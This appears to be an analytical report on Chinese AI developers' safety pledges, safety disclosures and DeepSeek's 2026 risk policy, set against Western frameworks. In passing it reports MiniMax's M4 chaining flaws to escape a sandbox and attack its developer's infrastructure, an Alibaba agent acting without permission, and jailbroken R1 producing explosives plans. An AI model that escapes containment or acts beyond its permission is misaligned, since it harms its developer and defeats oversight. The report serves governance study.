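| Revised version, July 2025 | CnAISDA, with CAICT leading | The same 17, plus Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE | Prevent risks in "frontier fields" and assess misuse in high-risk scenarios, without defining either | As in 2024 |
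| AIIA agent safety commitments, February 2026 | AIIA | 13 Chinese companies, which Concordia AI does not name | No details in Concordia AI's account | No details in Concordia AI's account |

Moonshot is the only one of the eight missing from the 2024 list, and it was not among the five that joined in 2025.

Pledges about AI agents became more common during 2026. In July, Baidu and other companies signed a pact on personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). On 4 November, CAICT led 20 organisations, including Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi, in launching a "self-discipline convention". ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures, which include privacy, compatibility between systems and faster adoption of agents in industry. One covers defences against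 hackers, but none mentions dangerous abilities or loss of control. The companies agreed to oversight by industry associations and the public, but the article describes no procedure for it.

### What CAICT took from Seoul and what it left out

The AIIA text came about seven months after the Seoul text and closely resembles it in places. Under both, companies should attack their own models to find weaknesses, explain what the models can and cannot do, and make people inside the company responsible for safety. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found some identical wording and saw good reason to believe that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. He describes a familiar pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an international idea, in the Communist Party's vocabulary, and then moves closer to the international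 version.

CAICT gave the AIIA text fuller sections on protecting data and infrastructure than the Seoul text has. It also added a call for "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", but did not explain what would be appropriate. The Seoul text has no specific line on open source, a subject that matters more in China, where most leading developers publish their weights.

The AIIA text's main omission is the thresholds at the centre of the Seoul text. Suppose Northbank, the invented start-up, had signed both pledges, and its testers found a month before launch that a new model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. Under the Seoul text, Northbank should already have published a threshold for that kind of risk. It would have to add safeguards until the risk fell below the threshold, and shelve the model if it couldn't. Under the AIIA text, Northbank should have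 a safety team, a named person in charge and a process for handling the problem, but it would choose its own "baseline" for acceptable risk and no clause would require it to cancel the launch.

Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to support AI companies and reassure them after its earlier crackdown on the technology industry. CAICT may also have wanted a long list of signatories. The organisers of the Seoul pledge approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only one signed. CAICT got 17 signatories for a much easier promise, so the difference does not show that companies respect CAICT more.

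The Seoul commitments give Chinese institutes a larger role than the AIIA commitments do. Companies that signed in Seoul are to set their thresholds with input from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate". They should also share details too sensitive to publish with the home government or a body it appoints. For Z.ai, that body could be CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The AIIA commitments have no comparable clause, so a company can sign them without agreeing to share test results with CAICT.

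CAICT could have filled these gaps when it revised the commitments in July 2025. The Shanghai framework, with its yellow and red lines, came out around the same World AI Conference as the revision, and the Shanghai laboratory helped to present the new text. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned in the same session that people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yet the revised commitments mention neither the framework nor any of those weapons. Concordia AI's conference newsletter, *Special Edition*, found that the first five commitments had not changed and that the sixth put slightly more weight on frontier safety without defining the risks. CAICT also removed the earlier references to agents and robots.

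The pledge did not require companies to adopt the Shanghai framework, so they did not reject the framework when they signed. The institutes did not combine the pledge, which nearly every large developer had signed, with the red lines that one institute had written. They may have expected companies to refuse, or CAICT may not have wanted to promote another institute's work. Either way, the pledges are a poor test of whether companies would accept specific advice on frontier risk.

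### Whether the signatories kept their promises

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because each company had to publish a document. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by an American organisation that evaluates AI models, supports this. By late 2025 it listed policies from 12 of the 20 companies that had agreed to the pledge. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI were among six with no safety framework. The other three were Inflection AI, the French company Mistral and a research institute in Abu Dhabi, so the failure was not limited to Chinese companies. MiniMax and 01.AI also had little time to meet the original deadline, since they joined only days before the Paris summit.

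The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has published conflicting findings on Z.ai. Its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) credited Z.ai with a published framework. But its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published framework. The later finding is probably right, because METR collects the documents themselves and had found none from Z.ai. The earlier entry may have relied on what Z.ai told the institute, which surveys companies about their practices. If so, Z.ai may have had an internal framework that it did not publish.

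Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments, so they broke no promise. DeepSeek has since published a risk policy of the kind the Seoul signatories promised.

It is much harder to judge whether companies have kept the AIIA commitments, because the commitments have no deadline and a company could meet most of them with ordinary security work. CAICT began collecting answers from companies in March 2025, and that July it and the AIIA used them to publish short summaries of 43 common practices online, about seven for each of the six original commitments. Concordia AI found the summaries generic and of little help in understanding what any one company does. The summaries show that companies answered CAICT's questions, which is a little more than signing, but they do not show that the pledge changed anything.

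A later change at ByteDance illustrates the difficulty. The first AIIA commitment is to establish a safety team or similar structure, and in October 2026 Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. This fits the pledge, but it came 22 months after ByteDance signed. The official warnings about OpenClaw, Xi's speech on AI risk and CAC's statement on loss of control all came in between, and any of them might have mattered more.

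The *AI Safety Index* reviewers advised Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to "move beyond passive deference to regulation" and do more safety research of their own. They called leaving the matter entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". This is deference to regulators, and a company that waits for instructions from CAC has little reason to act on a voluntary suggestion from the Shanghai laboratory. One of the seven reviewers was Zeng Yi, who leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a state institute. The panel gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D- and DeepSeek an F, but individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so Zeng's own view of the companies is not public.

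### DeepSeek's supposed absence

DeepSeek signed the AIIA commitments in December 2024, weeks before its R1 model made it famous. AI Frontiers wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round in July 2025. If DeepSeek had refused to renew the commitments once it was powerful enough to say no, that would be some of the best evidence against deference.

But DeepSeek probably did not refuse to sign. According to Concordia AI, the CAICT website showed five new companies joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. The revised text also presents the members of CnAISDA, which include none of the eight developers, as launching it. July 2025 therefore looks more like an update by the conveners than a new round of signing, and if so, DeepSeek's original signature still stood.

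DeepSeek may also have stayed away from the event for ordinary reasons, such as having few staff to spare for conferences. It may have disliked the new commitment to join international dialogue on AI safety, but no public evidence points to this. Its absence should count for very little either way, and so should its continued presence on the list if it never had to decide whether to stay.

### Executives, researchers and empty chairs

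A chief executive can commit a company's money and staff, while a researcher who signs a statement usually speaks only for themselves. Of the eight developers' chief executives, Zhang Peng of Z.ai has the clearest record. The UK government quoted Zhang in its announcement of the Seoul pledge. In October 2025 Zhang also signed an international statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found no signatory from DeepSeek or Alibaba. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had.

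Zhang's signatures are unusual and may well be sincere. But foreign governments and a foreign nonprofit organised the two efforts, so the signatures are not evidence of deference to a Chinese institute. If anything, they make Z.ai's AIIA signature harder to interpret, because Z.ai seems willing to sign safety statements for almost any organiser.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists and policy experts from China and the West. Their joint statement, issued from Shanghai in July 2025, warned that future AI systems might deceive people and escape control, and asked developers for safety assurances. The signatories that Concordia AI names include researchers at the Shanghai laboratory and one person from a Chinese model developer, Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun. Zhu is senior enough to influence StepFun's decisions, but StepFun is not one of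 the eight companies, and Concordia AI names no signatories from them.

Company representatives were just as scarce among the prominent speakers at the 2026 World AI Conference's safety events. The headline speakers at Concordia AI's forum were Yoshua Bengio, Alondra Nelson, Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan and the United Nations envoy Amandeep Singh Gill. CnAISDA held a closed-door evening on frontier safety on 18 July. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) names four speakers, three from Tsinghua and one from the Shanghai laboratory. Xue spoke at both events, so the two lists contain eight people, none of them company executives. Both lists omit people who spoke in smaller sessions or from the floor. The more than 70 participants on 18 July included "enterprises", but the institute does not say which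 ones.

That evening, Xu Wei of Tsinghua presented work on safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai laboratory presented a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety capabilities are. Developers should have had plenty to say about both subjects. An institute that wanted companies to use such a grading model would normally want one of them on stage to describe trying it. Companies may have done so in private, and Graylin and colleagues saw major developers in workshops at the same conference. But the institutes seem to have presented frontier safety mostly to one another and to foreign guests.

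Lower-level staff do work together on documents. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists two Alibaba Cloud employees as contributors, alongside staff from CAICT, the Beijing Academy of AI and Zeng's institute. This gives Alibaba and the institutes a chance to exchange ideas. The list does not show whether the two employees could pass anything on to the team that trains Qwen, or whether they did more than comment on a draft.

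### What a signature is worth

The AIIA pledge places almost no burden on a company, and signing brings benefits at home and abroad. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by Bengio, highlighted the 17 companies' commitments, as China Daily reported. The companies received this recognition even though the public summaries of their work contained little detail.

Refusing to sign could be riskier, because MIIT backs both CAICT and the AIIA. Singer notes that recommendations from AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020, together with a joint industry pledge, became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that remembers this may sign because it expects new rules, just as it might register for CAICT's tests. DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 conference similarly describes officials and academics giving signals on stage that companies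 "may benefit from aligning with".

Some invented numbers show how little a signature should then change anyone's mind. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a company would really follow a state institute on frontier risk. Suppose also that 95 percent of such companies would sign the AIIA pledge, and that 85 percent of the others would sign it too, to please MIIT or look responsible. After the company signs, the chance rises only to about 22 percent:

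(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.85) ≈ 0.22

A refusal would be stronger evidence, since it would lower the chance to about 8 percent. Moonshot is the closest case to a refusal, but nobody has reported whether CAICT invited it. There is no obvious sign that staying off the list hurt the company, which went on to release one of China's strongest models. This is modest evidence that refusing harms a company less than it appears to from outside, at least if the company is a start-up that the government wants to succeed. Moonshot also appears to have acted on safety while off the list. According to an October 2026 headline from Concordia AI, it had curbed the use of its Kimi models for cyber offence.

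A pledge would be better evidence if it required something a company would rather not give, such as access to a model before release or a promise to stop at an institute's red line. The Seoul pledge came closest, since it required public risk thresholds and a promise not to deploy models whose risks exceeded them. Z.ai signed it at the highest level but still had not published a framework 16 months after the deadline.

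## Safety results and citations in company reports

If a state institute had tested a model before release, or persuaded its developer to add a safeguard, the developer could easily mention it in the report that accompanies the model. Chinese developers publish many such reports but seldom include safety results. Most of the tests they describe for their leading models are their own or come from foreign researchers.

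### A count of 857 releases

SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, published the largest count in October 2026. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers (the eight companies discussed here and StepFun) had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives the main findings. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6 percent. Nine releases had a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813.

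The Russian security news site SecurityLab reports in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026) that SemiAnalysis counted only concrete results on harmful answers, attempts to get around safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities, and that each result had to belong to a particular version of a model. If Northbank, the invented start-up, published a refusal test for version 2 of its model and then released version 2.1 without a new test, version 2.1 would have no matching result, even if the two versions were nearly identical.

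Another 16 models had results published after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. These and the nine make up 25 of the 31 releases with a matched result, and neither account explains the timing of the other six. Another 13 releases are in neither the group of 31 nor the 813 with no disclosure. Perhaps their developers published something too vague to match to a version.

Very little of this material concerned frontier risk. Of the nine results available at launch, four covered behavioural safety and three covered abilities in cyberattacks or biology. According to SecurityLab, Z.ai came closest to a real assessment of dangerous abilities, with GLM-5.3.

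The 3.6 percent figure makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. The sample averages about 95 releases per company, so it must include many small or specialised models that nobody would test for help with biological weapons. It also starts in 2021, before most developers anywhere published such tests. But SemiAnalysis also found no published results for 93 percent of the reasoning models, which are newer and generally more capable, so old and minor models can't be the whole explanation.

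A model with no published result may still have been tested, because Chinese law requires tests that the public never sees. According to ChinaTalk, a company that files a chatbot with CAC has to submit a safety report of more than 100 pages. ChinaTalk found 67 registered products and algorithms from Alibaba and three from DeepSeek. Some of the 813 releases must have gone through this process, although it deals mainly with content.

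Companies may also test privately for frontier risks. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, relays an anonymous claim that DeepSeek tests new models for dangerous capabilities before release without telling outsiders. The post's author put the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests of this kind at less than one in five. The claim fits the DigiTimes report that DeepSeek had quietly completed a frontier-risk evaluation, but both rely on unnamed sources, who could be the same people.

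SemiAnalysis concluded that safety concerns in China currently affect existing services more than the pace at which companies develop and release new models. The state also plans for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A company that releases a model without waiting for an institute to test it may be following what it sees as the government's higher priority.

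### How the companies compare with American ones

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese developers, so its figures can't show whether these developers publish less than their competitors. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of summer 2026 allows that comparison for Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Its reviewers graded nine companies in six areas. The table gives the three Chinese companies' grades alongside OpenAI's.

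| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | C |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | C+ |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | C |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B- |

The Chinese companies did best on current harms, a category that depends heavily on public benchmarks for things like harmful answers and fairness. Reviewers found that Alibaba's models did better on these than expected and that the company was fairly open about the models' tendency to misbehave. They also thought Alibaba had properly handled an incident in which one of its agents acted without permission. Z.ai and Alibaba got slightly better grades for safety frameworks because they have dedicated safety teams.

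All three failed on risk assessment, which covers what a company has done to test its current flagship model. Three of the six indicators in this area concern outsiders:

- whether independent experts check the company's own safety evaluations
- whether unaffiliated experts can test the model before release
- whether the company pays people who find flaws in its safeguards

According to the Future of Life Institute, the Chinese companies and France's Mistral offered "little to no substance to assess".

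The American reports name government testers, while the Future of Life Institute's evidence on the three Chinese flagship models names no outside tester for biological, chemical or cyber risks. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 includes tests by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 includes the British institute's simulated attack on a corporate network. Still, none of the leading American companies had run controlled trials on its flagship model to measure how much more harm a person could do with its help, and almost none had a truly independent review of its evaluations. Some outside testers also depended on the developer for payment.

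Legal differences explain part of this contrast. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to state how far third parties were involved. An American company that names CAISI in a report may be complying with that law. China has no comparable national rule, so a Chinese company can publish a report without naming any third party.

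A company can name a government tester in its report without letting the tester decide anything. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" but below "Critical" for biological and cyber risks under its own thresholds, and CAISI's results were one source of evidence among several. If Alibaba reported a test by the Shanghai AI Laboratory in this way, that would not show that the laboratory had decided anything.

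The index can also credit companies for obeying the law. In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers had commended Chinese companies for safety practices that domestic rules encouraged or required, including labeling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Six months later, Z.ai's overall grade had fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek's from D to F, while Alibaba's stayed at D-. The reviewers thought all three grades largely reflected China's regulatory environment rather than independent leadership on safety.

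A draft recommended standard from Shanghai for testing models that handle several kinds of media could eventually change what companies put in their reports. The draft, which the Future of Life Institute summarised for the reviewers, lists several frontier risks, including malicious software, help with biological or chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and self-improvement. But its evaluation section covers only cyberattacks, including abilities such as writing malicious code, cracking passwords and producing phishing emails. A company would set up an evaluation committee, run the tests and write a report with its methods, error analysis and suggested improvements. The summary does not indicate that the company would have to publish the report. It was also unclear whether the standard would apply beyond Shanghai, and Z.ai is in Beijing, while DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Zhejiang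 province.

### Tests in the flagship reports

The next table shows which safety tests, or tests of dangerous abilities, developers have described for six recent models. For V4, GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 Max, it relies on the Future of Life Institute's evidence on biological, chemical and cyber risks, so these models may have had other safety tests.

| Model | Tests described | Who made or ran them | Link to a state institute |
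|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, in *Nature* | Six public benchmarks for harmful answers, bias and refusals; DeepSeek's own questions; jailbreaks | Mostly Western researchers, and DeepSeek | None among the public benchmarks |
| DeepSeek-V4 | None for these risks | Not applicable | None found |
| GLM-5 | A hacking benchmark, CyberGym; safety evaluations with no details on biology or chemistry | Berkeley researchers made CyberGym | None found |
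| GLM-5.3 | CyberGym, ExploitBench and a search for flaws in real software | Z.ai, two universities and several security firms | Tsinghua University took part |
| Qwen 3.5 Max | None for these risks | Not applicable | None found |
| MiniMax M4 | Hacking and code-breaking, during evaluation and training | MiniMax | None known |

A high score on a cybersecurity test can be a reason to worry about misuse or a selling point for a company that sells security tools. CyberGym measures whether a model can find and reproduce known flaws in real open-source software. Anthropic used it in assessing the cyber risk of Opus 4.7. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2 percent but described CyberGym only as a public benchmark of this ability, and the Future of Life Institute judged the result irrelevant to risk assessment.

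This distinction also matters for OpenCompass, the Shanghai laboratory's scoring service. Many of its tests measure abilities such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. A developer that quotes an OpenCompass score is using a state laboratory's work, but only to show how capable its model is. Counting these mentions as safety citations would greatly exaggerate the laboratory's influence on frontier risk.

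GLM-5.3 has the table's closest link to a state institute, but that link is weak. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Z.ai's partners as researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Tsinghua is a founding member of CnAISDA, but neither the Shanghai laboratory nor CAICT is on the list. The partners found 2,436 weaknesses in other people's software, not in the model, though the article calls the work "red-teaming". The work helped Z.ai demonstrate what the model could do, but it is little evidence of whether Z.ai took anyone's advice on limiting it.

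MiniMax's description of M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, is much more alarming. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax found M4 could break modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks. M4 could also combine several software flaws to escape from a sandbox, gain greater control of an outside machine and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company responded by strengthening its internal defences.

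MiniMax, a Chinese developer, found a frontier risk in its own tests, disclosed it publicly and changed something as a result. It had an obvious interest in protecting its own systems and did not need an institute to tell it so. Cases like this are a general problem for claims of institute influence, because the strongest developers have access to their models months before outsiders do, and those that test properly will often find the worst problems first.

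### What Nature's referees changed

DeepSeek's R1 paper is a better-documented example of outside influence, though the influence came from journal referees, not Chinese institutes. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a technical report that contained little about safety. It then submitted a version to *Nature*, which published it that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). According to a *Nature* editorial, referees had pointed out the lack of information about safety tests. DeepSeek added a section explaining how it had evaluated R1 and compared it with competing models.

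The six public benchmarks in that section include HarmBench from American researchers, a bias test from New York University and a set of hostile prompts from Anthropic. DeepSeek also wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English and tried to jailbreak R1. It judged the model's built-in safety to be moderate, at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and judged the model safer when combined with a separate system that screens questions and answers. Someone who downloads the weights would have to add such a system. DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives.

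These tests measure whether a model will answer a harmful request, but not how much the answer would help someone build a biological weapon or whether the model would deceive its developer. The section was a clear improvement on the original report, but it covered little of what the Shanghai laboratory would test in R1 that year.

The referees' influence is unusually easy to trace because the early version of the paper had no safety section, and DeepSeek added one after they criticized it. The referees also had leverage because DeepSeek wanted to publish in *Nature*, one of the world's most prestigious journals. The state institutes have less to offer. A CAICT certificate may help sell a model to a Chinese bank, but it won't impress researchers the way a *Nature* paper does.

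However, the referees changed only what DeepSeek disclosed. R1's weights had been public for about eight months when the paper came out, so no test result could have affected the release. A state institute that persuaded a company to publish more tests might likewise improve disclosure without affecting the release.

### Listed companies and their investors

Investors might also push for more disclosure. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, according to CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, and MiniMax listed the next day. A company that sells shares to the public must describe in its prospectus the risks that could materially damage its business. A dispute with CAC qualifies, because CAC can keep a product off the Chinese market. Advice from the Shanghai laboratory would qualify only if ignoring it could cost the company money.

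A prospectus would be useful evidence of deference if it told investors that the company might delay a product because of an institute's findings. Such a statement would count for more than one in a press release, because lawyers check a prospectus closely and directors can be liable for false statements in it. Deference to an institute would not be shown by a long passage on AI regulation, which would be evidence of legal duties to regulators, or by a general warning that AI might cause harm, which would protect the company if investors later sued.

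Becoming a listed company did not quickly make Z.ai more open about frontier risk. Five months after the listing, it still had not published a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute found no clear governance structure or whistleblowing policy. Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer the institute's survey, and reviewers considered it more transparent than Alibaba or DeepSeek. It is hard to credit the listing for that, since Z.ai had already signed international safety pledges.

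### How much a citation can show

Suppose Northbank's engineers decide in March to make their new model refuse requests for malware. In May, while writing the technical report, one of them finds a Shanghai laboratory paper that recommends the same thing and adds it to the references. The citation is accurate, but the paper didn't influence the decision, though an outsider might reasonably infer that it did.

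Researchers also cite work because it is well known, because a former colleague wrote it or because it provides a convenient definition. A Chinese company has an extra reason to cite a state laboratory, since it is an easy way to show respect. The same caution applies to DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy, which refers to the Shanghai framework. A citation is better evidence of deference when the company connects it to a specific decision, such as adopting a threshold or delaying a release.

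The lack of citations is weak evidence in the other direction, mainly because there are so few places where one could appear. An invented figure shows the scale of the problem. Suppose companies had followed an institute's advice on one release in ten, or about 86 of the 857, and published safety results for those releases at the same rate as for the rest. Only about three of the 86 would then have a published safety result in which the company could mention the institute:

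857 × 0.10 × 0.036 ≈ 3

SemiAnalysis's count is therefore compatible with a fair amount of hidden deference. It is equally compatible with none.

The institutes' own practices also discourage citations. Because CAICT anonymises most of its results, a company with a poor rating has no reason to identify itself by crediting CAICT, even if it used the results to fix the model. A company with a good rating might mention it, so published citations would tend to come from tests that required no change to the model.

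Companies that sell abroad may have another reason to stay quiet. According to the Future of Life Institute, the American government has accused DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba of supporting the Chinese military, which Z.ai and Alibaba deny. An English-language report that described close work with a Chinese state laboratory could make foreign customers more suspicious, even if the work only tested whether the model would help someone make a nerve agent.

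## DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 and where its ideas come from

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe AI risks that refers to the Shanghai framework. The reference is the best written evidence so far that a state institute's work has influenced a leading Chinese developer. But DeepSeek uses the framework for only one step of its process. Its definitions of the risks closely follow a European code of practice, and its own staff make every release decision.

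The document was online only briefly. By 4 December it had disappeared from DeepSeek's transparency page, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on copies that readers had saved. Guancha gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have found a mistake or disliked the headlines asking whether it was giving up open weights, or an official may have objected. The policy could still be in force, since the document was only the public summary of an internal framework, as Zhao (2026) explained in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*.

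### How a model gets through the process

DeepSeek's policy covers four risks: large-scale cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek calls these systemic risks, and IThome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) shows that the company uses the term as another name for frontier risks.

DeepSeek offers its models both as an online service and as downloadable weights, and it approves the two separately under the policy. The safety filters on its servers protect only the online service.

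Before a release, DeepSeek's evaluators ask three questions about each risk: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that release channel can make the risk acceptable. Liu Xiaojie (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that they ask the second question because a model that can deceive people may have no tendency to do so. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, the evaluators test the model again with the service filters off.

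They also compare the model, one risk at a time, with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. They ignore overall rankings because a model that is mediocre in general might still be among the best at breaking into computers. The comparison puts the model at one of three levels for each risk.

| Level | The model's ability in that risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
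|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Complete the normal safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse how close the model is to a red line, reduce the risks, test without service filters, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Show and record a sufficient safety margin below the red line, and get the committee's approval |

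The table below uses an invented model, Heron, and invented scores to show how this works. A higher score means a more dangerous ability. DeepSeek's real process relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*.

| Risk | Heron | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Heron's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 62 | 55 | 80 | L2 |
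| Chemical and biological | 48 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 58 | 70 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 35 | 50 | L1 |

Because of the cyber score, DeepSeek must do a red-line analysis. The evaluators find that Heron would help an amateur look for software flaws but could not complete an attack on a well-defended company. Engineers train Heron to refuse more requests for malware, and the evaluators retest it without the service filters. DeepSeek decides to give the model to security firms a month before everyone else. The committee also considers the benefit to defenders, who could run Heron on their own machines. It approves the release, and DeepSeek publishes the weights.

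If Heron had scored 82 on cyberattacks, it would have been at L3. If the evaluators then found hardly any margin below the red line, DeepSeek could not publish the weights, but it might still offer Heron online with filters, under a separate approval. It could also pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, options listed in Phoenix's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

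### What the lowest level lets through

A model's level depends on what other developers have already published. If Moonshot released a model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model might have most of that ability and still be L1. DeepSeek could argue that its release would add little danger, because a criminal could download Moonshot's model instead. That argument is reasonable, but weaker if DeepSeek's model is much cheaper to run.

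Cheng (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek has a general rule against releasing a model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable. This rule could block the release of a dangerous L1 model. However, according to accounts of the policy, the red-line analysis is required only from L2 upwards.

DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 would probably be rated L1 for every risk. Concordia AI tested the model in five areas and found its dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open and closed models in all of them. If DeepSeek's evaluators agreed, the company could publish such a model without applying the Shanghai red lines or asking its ethics committee.

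But the same assessment shows that a model can be L1 without being safe. V4 Pro beat human baselines on some biology tests. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, but people who download the weights don't get the guardrails.

### Comparing the policy with earlier frameworks

The next table sets the policy beside four documents that DeepSeek could have drawn on.

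| Document | Severe risks covered | What limits a release | Who decides or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy | Cyberattack, chemical and biological, manipulation, loss of control | Comparison with other models, then red lines | An internal committee, for L2 and L3 weights |
| Shanghai framework, first version | Misuse (including cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation), loss of control, accidents and wider effects on society | Yellow lines as early warnings, red lines as limits | The developer |
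| EU code of practice | DeepSeek's four, plus radiological and nuclear weapons | Risk levels that the company defines, with a safety margin | The company, often with outside evaluators, under the European AI Office |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 version | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | "High" and "Critical" levels of ability | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
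| TC260's framework, version 3.0 | A broad range, including cyberattacks and loss of control | No set levels for releasing a model | Companies, since it is voluntary |

### Definitions from Europe

DeepSeek's definitions of the risks are nearly identical to the EU's. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) helps makers of general-purpose AI models show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. DeepSeek's definition, as Zhao reports it, is almost a translation of that phrase.

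Both texts then list the same seven behaviours in the same order: self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and creating or improving AI systems without human help. On weapons, both list the same six stages, also in the same order: design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use. Their definitions of harmful manipulation also match closely, and both mention large populations and influential decision-makers.

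Two teams working separately probably would not have written such similar lists. The EU published its code in July 2025, well before DeepSeek's policy, so the wording must have come from the EU code.

DeepSeek also uses the EU's term "systemic risk" as the AI Act does, for risks tied to a model's high-impact capabilities. In the first version of the Shanghai framework, the term instead meant the effects on society as AI spreads.

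DeepSeek did not copy the code completely. It left out radiological and nuclear weapons, which the Shanghai laboratory's tests don't cover either. It also compares models for a different purpose. Under the code, a company can skip some work if its model is similarly safe to one that has already passed a full risk assessment. DeepSeek compares its models with the strongest competitors, whether or not anyone has shown those to be safe.

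METR's (2025) sample framework for companies follows the code more fully. It has sections on independent external evaluators, serious incidents and the risks of using a model inside the company. The published accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe no equivalent sections.

### Red lines from Shanghai

According to Guancha, DeepSeek based its red-line analysis on version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. The analysis covers five types of red line across the four risk areas, probably because it separates chemical and biological red lines, as Concordia AI's assessment separates the two subjects. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* also reports that DeepSeek referred to the framework's red-line categories.

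Neither account quotes the sentence in which DeepSeek refers to the framework, so the exact wording is unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek credits the EU code. A column on the Sina website, *DeepSeek的AI安全红线政策，符合国内的监管要求吗？* (2026), claims that the whole policy drew on the framework and other frontier research, but it offers no evidence for this and carries a notice that AI generated it. Guancha's account is more specific and more credible.

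The Shanghai framework has changed since July 2025, and DeepSeek used version 2.0. The first version set out six stages for a developer: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, judging them, reducing them and overseeing the whole process. A red line marked an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line gave early warning of one. The two lines separated the laboratory's three risk zones.

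DeepSeek also took over the framework's method for describing a red line. The method has three parts:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people can use the model. An ability to find software flaws is more dangerous in weights that anyone can download than in a service that can block users.
- **Threat source:** who or what might cause the harm, such as a criminal group or the model itself.
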